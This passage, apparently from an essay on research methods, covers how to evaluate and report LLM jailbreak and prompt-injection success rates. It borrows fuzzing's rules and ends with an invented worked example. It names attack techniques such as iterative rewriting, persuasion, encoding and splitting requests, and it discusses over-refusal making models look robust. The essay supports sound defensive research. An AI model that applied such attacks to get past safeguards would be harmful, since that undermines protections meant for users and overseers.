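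*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also distinguishes refusal from robustness. Under TAP, which searches through many rewrites of a request, the success rate was 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5. The study attributes this difference largely to Fable 5 more often refusing to engage. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but a test with only harmful requests can't show whether the model has become too cautious in general.

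An agent can also look safe because it didn't finish its work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of only 3.2%, compared with an average of 19.6% across models. *INFUSE* warns against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit had cut off the model's runs. It also reports how often each model refused and how well each did its tasks with and without an attack, which makes such cases easier to spot.

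### How AI developers report robustness

Developers publish many of their robustness results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Some cards now report results for different numbers of attempts. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 also separates prompt injection results by setting and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports later results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

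| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

A success rate measured at only one attempt budget doesn't show how much attacks vary in difficulty. In the graphical interface results, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt. If every attack had that chance on each attempt, about 98% would succeed within 20 attempts. Only 78.6% succeeded within 200, so some were far harder than others.

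Small differences on the Gray Swan benchmark are hard to interpret without a confidence interval or the number of test cases. If there were 500 cases, for example, Opus 5's 2.0% would be 10 successful attacks and Mythos 5's 2.6% would be 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were independent, the true success rate of the same attacks could be as high as about 2.3%, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three.

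Figures from different developers may not measure the same thing. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, and on an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the model read. Both figures are shares of attack attempts. At 3.77% per attempt, the success rate after 15 attempts could be anywhere from 3.77% to 44%, depending on how the successes are spread over the test cases, so the 3.77% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts.

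The same question arises for a coding test of Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, the model resisted very well. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, attackers could have succeeded at least once in up to 56% of scenarios.

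OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement on those tests, but a response without a refusal isn't always useful to an attacker, and an attacker with many attempts might do better.

OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing, followed by fixes, as evidence that Astra is more robust. Running the same prompts again after the fixes mainly checks whether the fixes work. A new search for jailbreaks is better evidence about the remaining weaknesses, especially if readers know how many people took part, how long they spent and what they knew about the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defenses work, since a determined attacker may find out.

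Developers and outsiders can also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. A published success criterion would let others check such claims.

Results can also go out of date with the next release. In the outside test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, a single persuasive rewrite succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 but 7.63% on a later point release. Fixed disguises, such as encoding or splitting a request, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, so testing only those would have missed the newer model's weakness to persuasion.

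## Which fuzzing rules carry over, and what should a report contain?

Fuzzing results don't go out of date in this way, because anyone can download the same version of a program years later and run the same fuzzers on it. Jailbreak researchers often can't get the same version of a commercial model again, which is one of several reasons fuzzing's rules need changes before they suit jailbreaks.

Jailbreak researchers have borrowed fuzzing's search methods more readily than its evaluation rules. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists four attacks built on fuzzing: FuzzLLM, LLM-Fuzzer, TurboFuzzLLM and PAPILLON.

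The guide *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls most directly for borrowing the rules as well. It argues that fuzzing is one case of a general problem, and that any security experiment with a random component, including an attack generator, needs several runs, a statistical test that suits the data, and an effect size.

Xu and colleagues also tried their fuzzing framework on prompt search. They added 16 random tokens to an instruction for a very small language model, changed the tokens thousands of times, and counted a success whenever the model's response began with a particular token. Replacing all 16 tokens each time gave a success rate closer to the long-run value than changing one or two. This suggests that attacks that revise a prompt gradually need longer tests. But the experiment didn't require anyone to judge whether a response was harmful,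 which is the hardest part of measuring jailbreaks.

Neither work takes fuzzing's other rules one at a time. Taken together, the two literatures suggest these answers:

| Fuzzing rule | Does it carry over? | Main change for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fair baseline | Yes | Add the unchanged request, with equal attempts |
| Do many runs | In part | More requests usually help more than more runs |
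| Run for 24 hours and state the time | Only the disclosure | Report success at several budgets |
| Vary the seeds | In part | Starting prompts may belong to the attack |
| Count known bugs | No | Use a written standard and human labels |
| Share a benchmark | In part | Keep some requests private |
| Release code and data | In part | Restrict access to working prompts |

### Baselines, runs and budgets

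In the survey by Schloegel and colleagues, 23% of fuzzing papers left out a relevant leading fuzzer or the tool that the new fuzzer extended. A jailbreak paper makes the same mistake if it doesn't test the unchanged request as a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending that request once and also as many times as the attack is allowed. They also recommend keeping the result for each request, so readers can see which ones succeeded with the attack but not with repetition alone.

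Another useful baseline removes the new idea and keeps everything else. Schloegel and colleagues did this by replacing DARWIN's evolutionary algorithm with random choices. Similarly, if an attack uses a language model to choose among persuasion techniques, its developers can test a version that chooses at random.

A report should also give the version number of each baseline, because baselines improve. By the time Klees and colleagues compared AFLFast with AFL, AFL's developers had adopted some of AFLFast's ideas.

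The rule about repeated runs needs more adjustment, because a jailbreak test already repeats the attack on many requests. If the attack starts afresh on each request, one run on 200 requests estimates the success rate for requests in general more precisely than ten runs on 20 requests, for the same amount of work. Repeating complete runs matters mainly when the requests share a random stage, such as the training of a rewriting model. Nguyen and colleagues warn against confusing the two kinds of repetition, and count their 100 responses per request as one experiment.

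Schloegel and colleagues let researchers replace the ten-run minimum with a calculation of how many runs they need to detect a difference of a given size. Jailbreak researchers can calculate the number of requests in the same way.

A 24-hour limit makes little sense for jailbreaks, and counting attempts suits them better than it suits fuzzing. Schloegel and colleagues criticized a paper that gave every fuzzer the same number of executions, because this favored slow fuzzers. But when a provider limits calls to its model, an attacker can still spend as long as they like preparing each one.

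Uncounted preparation can still make a comparison unfair. In four fuzzing papers, the new fuzzer got preprocessing time on top of the time all the fuzzers received. A jailbreak paper gives an attack the same advantage if it leaves that attack's preparation out of the budget.

### Starting prompts

The word "seed" can cause confusion because in machine learning it usually means a number that sets up a random number generator. In a jailbreak paper, "three seeds" could mean three starting prompts or three random repetitions.

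Fuzzing researchers usually give every fuzzer the same starting files. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that did not, three of them because a fuzzer worked differently or couldn't process a certain kind of file. Such exceptions are more common with jailbreaks, because a handwritten starting prompt may be the attack's main idea. Giving that prompt to GCG would create a new attack. Instead of giving every attack the same prompt, researchers can describe the starting prompts and test each attack with several of them. If they also test another attack with the handwritten prompt, they can report that combination separately.

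*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* calls for researchers to report results across an attack's configurations as a minimum standard. This adds little work, because they only need to report configurations they have already tested.

### Crashes and harm

The rule about counting known bugs doesn't carry over, because people can disagree about whether a response is harmful. Schloegel and colleagues recommend confirming a crash by rerunning the input on a copy of the program without the fuzzer's added code. Resending a jailbreak prompt can show whether the model still gives the same kind of response, but it can't settle whether that response is harmful.

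By planting a secret, researchers can tell whether an attack succeeded with something closer to the certainty of a crash. In *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in research on language models and security, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key and told them not to reveal it. An attack succeeded if the key appeared in the response, so they didn't need a judge. This method works well for studying how a setting affects a model's resistance to attacks. But a model that protects a key may still help someone build a weapon, so the result can't replace a success rate on harmful requests. Fuzzing researchers had a similar problem with artificial bugs, which were easy to count but unlike real ones.

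Evaluations that use a new measure of success should also report an established one. The developers of EcoFuzz, a fuzzer from 2020, showed that it found more paths through programs than its rivals. Schloegel and colleagues tested it on three of those programs and found that it generally covered less code. EcoFuzz's developers replied that they had designed it to find many paths with few executions. Both results could be correct, but readers of the original paper could easily have assumed that more paths meant more coverage. Similarly, a team that invents a jailbreak judge can also report results from a widely used one.

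### Targets that change

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and found that 73.6% did not identify the exact model they had tested. None of those papers discussed the problem.

A model's name is often not enough to identify what was tested. In the secret-key test, with about 1,000 attacks per version, the success rate was 4.6% on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. Open models also vary because people distribute compressed copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely. On Llama 2 7B compressed to four bits per number, the success rate was 4.0% on a copy from Ollama and 29.6% on one from TheBloke. Two teams could therefore both report testing "Llama 2 7B, 4-bit" and get rates that differ sevenfold.

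For an open model, researchers can name the exact file. For a hosted model, they can give the version and dates, but the provider may still change a filter without telling anyone. Alternating between attacks, instead of finishing one before starting the other, makes such a change more likely to affect both equally. Sending the same control prompts at the start and end can reveal a change. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting a fuzzing run into separate periods if the fuzzer's code changes partway through. Jailbreak researchers could do the same when the target changes.

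### Benchmarks and released materials

Unlike a program tested by fuzzing, a language model can learn from a jailbreak benchmark if the benchmark leaks into its training data. To measure the possible effect of such leaks, Evertz and colleagues trained a model to find vulnerable code with some of the test examples in its training data. Including 20% of them raised its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11.

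Models don't always memorize a published benchmark. The same team gave seven other models the first half of 100 code-change descriptions from a public dataset, and none of the models completed any of them. But developers have more reason to train on jailbreak requests, since doing so is a straightforward way to teach refusal. Evertz and colleagues recommend testing a model on data from after its training cutoff.

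Researchers can still share most of the testing process. The first release of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark introduced a way to measure resistance to attack, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* adds a complete procedure from experimental design to grading. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also calls for shared benchmarks but criticizes existing ones for relying too heavily on success rates. It proposes measuring additional properties, such as whether an attack works consistently and transfers to other models.

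Released code and data let others check a result but don't guarantee that it is right. Five of the eight fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues re-examined had earned badges for their released materials, yet the team couldn't fully confirm the claims of any. The materials did help the team find mistakes, such as the lowered memory limit in MemLock's tests.

Releasing jailbreak materials is riskier than releasing crashing inputs found by fuzzing. A fuzzing researcher can report a bug privately and publish the input once programmers have fixed it, but nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an open model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their runnable versions of published attacks could make misuse easier, and they call for responsible release practices.

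Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the information that auditors need while handling sensitive outputs appropriately. For example, evaluators could publish the scoring code, the request identifiers and the result of every attempt, but share working prompts and full responses only with vetted researchers and the model's developer. Anyone could then check the statistics, though only those researchers and the developer could check the labels.

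### Is a success rate worth measuring?

Red-teamers don't need to report a rate if they only want to show that a model can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a result an "existence proof". The report still has to identify the target, quote or securely share the full response, and explain which policy the response breaks. But one example can't show that model X is safer than model Y, since a determined team could probably jailbreak both.

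Others accept that success rates can be measured but doubt that ranking attacks is worth researchers' time. In *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (2025), an essay for ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando argues that jailbreak research has become a contest for slightly higher success rates. He wants papers to uncover new kinds of vulnerability or study new kinds of system, rather than present another role-play story that raises the success rate by five percentage points. He argues that getting around a patch with a small change teaches researchers little, because they already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He also notes that people still test robustness with the original GCG, not its slightly better successors.

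The statistics support much of this argument. On the usual test sets, a five-point lead is often indistinguishable from chance, so many small improvements may not be real.

But Rando's own standard sometimes requires a success rate. He would value, for example, an attack that can "systematically bypass" a defense that people believe is strong, and showing this takes more than one example. Developers also need to know which existing attacks to test their defenses with.

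Results for individual requests can help researchers find the new vulnerabilities that Rando wants. Suppose ten older attacks leave 30 of 100 requests unbroken, and a new attack breaks 25 requests, including 20 of those 30. Its 25% success rate might put it last in a ranking, but it probably exploits a vulnerability that the older attacks missed. Schloegel and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether other leading fuzzers can also find a new bug.

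Rando also discusses colleagues' reply that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agrees, but would still prefer researchers to choose more promising problems when they can.

Cost is a more practical objection for small groups. Testing eight attacks on five models with 400 requests, 100 attempts per request and ten complete runs would take 16 million responses. A group that can't afford this can make a narrower claim. Comparing two attacks and the unchanged request on one model, with 100 requests and 20 attempts each, takes 6,000 responses. That comparison could establish a large difference between the attacks on that model, but not a general ranking. Nguyen and colleagues limited their own claims in this way.

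Claims about real-world risk take the most resources to support, and few small groups could do it. Estimating how often criminals would get useful help requires knowing what they ask for, how hard they try, and whether the answers work. Nguyen and colleagues say their recommendations don't provide a validated measure of real-world harm.

### A reporting standard

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare only matching quantities, check that complying with each request would count as harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. Nguyen and colleagues list in detail the records that another team would need in order to check or repeat an evaluation. The table combines this advice with the fuzzing rules. Meeting most of the table's minimum requirements takes little more than careful record-keeping, while meeting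 the ideal may require new experiments.

| Item | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Existence, ranking or risk; the attacker's access and knowledge | Main comparison chosen and published before testing |
| Success | Written definition and score threshold | Separate definitions for different kinds of harm |
| Rate | Whether it counts requests or responses; attempts allowed | Success at every budget up to the limit |
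| Requests | Source, selection rule and identifiers | Expert review; new requests that nobody used for tuning |
| Target | Exact version, settings, safeguards and test dates | Control prompts; a repeat in a second setup |
| Attack | Code version, starting prompts and all configurations tried | Equal tuning effort for every attack |
| Effort | Stopping rule; calls to the target and other models | Preparation, computation, failed calls and retries |
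| Baseline | Unchanged request with equal attempts | Versions of the attack without each new component |
| Judge | Version and instructions; any role in the attack; a human-checked sample | Error rates for each attack and target |
| Uncertainty | Interval for the main difference, using paired results | Repeated complete runs; correction for multiple comparisons |
| Defense, if any | An adaptive attack; share of harmless requests blocked | Human testers who know how the defense works |
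| Records | Result for each request | Every attempt, with restricted access to prompts and responses |

Records are easy to keep but often impossible to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because earlier work had not logged enough detail. They also found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

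Even researchers who recommend these practices don't always follow them all. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that they did not document repeated runs of their whole experiment, a saved history of attempts, or a formal procedure for human labels, so readers can judge how far to trust the results.

### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented. A team tests two attacks, and a defense that filters prompts, on 100 requests. A short report might read:

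> Attack B had a success rate of 71%, compared with 42% for attack A. Our filter reduced attack B's success rate to 12%.

Readers would conclude that B is much stronger than A and that the filter stops most attacks. A fuller report would begin with the setup.

| Item | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Claims | Compare A with B, and measure how much the filter helps; chose both comparisons before testing |
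| Attacker | Can send prompts and read responses, and knows how the filter works |
| Success | Specific, usable help that breaks a written policy |
| Requests | 100 new requests that two experts checked against the policy |
| Target | One exact copy of an open model, at a temperature of 0.8 |
| Attacks | A picks from 40 handwritten templates; B uses another model to revise its prompt after each response |
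| Effort | 20 responses per request with no early stopping; B also makes 20 calls to its attacker model |
| Baseline | Each unchanged request, sent 20 times |
| Judge | A classifier that neither attack uses; two people then read the flagged responses to each request until they confirm a success or run out |
| Uncertainty | One complete run, with both attacks starting afresh on each request |
| Harmless use | 200 harmless requests on similar topics |
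| Records | Public results for every attempt; prompts and responses for vetted researchers |

The results would follow. Since there are 100 requests, each number is both a count and a percentage.

| Test | Flagged, 1 attempt | Flagged, 20 attempts | Confirmed, 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged requests | 5 | 40 | 31 |
| Attack A | 42 | 74 | 66 |
| Attack B | 30 | 71 | 52 |
| Filter, B's old prompts | 12 | – | – |
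| Filter, A adapted to it | 11 | 41 | 35 |
| Filter, B adapted to it | 7 | 58 | 44 |

The short report compared one attempt for A with 20 for B. When A and B each had 20 attempts, the classifier flagged successes on almost the same number of requests for both. But the human readers confirmed far fewer of B's, because many of its responses were stories without usable instructions.

After this check, A led B by 66 to 52, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 25 points; *p* = 0.024 in McNemar's test). A broke 24 requests that B did not, and B broke 10 that A did not. Repeating the requests unchanged broke 31, so B's revisions added only 21 points over repetition.

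The classifier may also have missed some successes. The readers checked 300 unflagged responses and found no harmful ones, but up to about 1% of such responses could still be harmful. Over 20 attempts, that could add about six points to A's rate and nine to B's, which would narrow A's lead but probably not eliminate it.

The team measured the filter's 12% by sending B's prompts once each, but B had developed those prompts against the model without the filter. When the team adapted both attacks to the filter, B led 44 to 35. B alone broke 21 requests and A alone broke 12, so the lead could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). A's advantage on the unprotected model therefore may not apply to the protected one.

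At least one of the two attacks broke 76 requests without the filter and 56 with it. Twenty-six requests broke only without the filter and six broke only with it, so the reduction was 20 points, with an interval from 10 to 30. The filter also blocked 14 of the 200 harmless requests, all of which the model had answered without it.

The team's summary would now read:

> With 20 attempts per request on the unprotected model, attack A broke 14 percentage points more requests than attack B (95% interval: 3 to 25). Our filter reduced the share of requests that at least one attack broke from 76% to 56%, and blocked 7% of harmless requests. Stronger attacks may break more.
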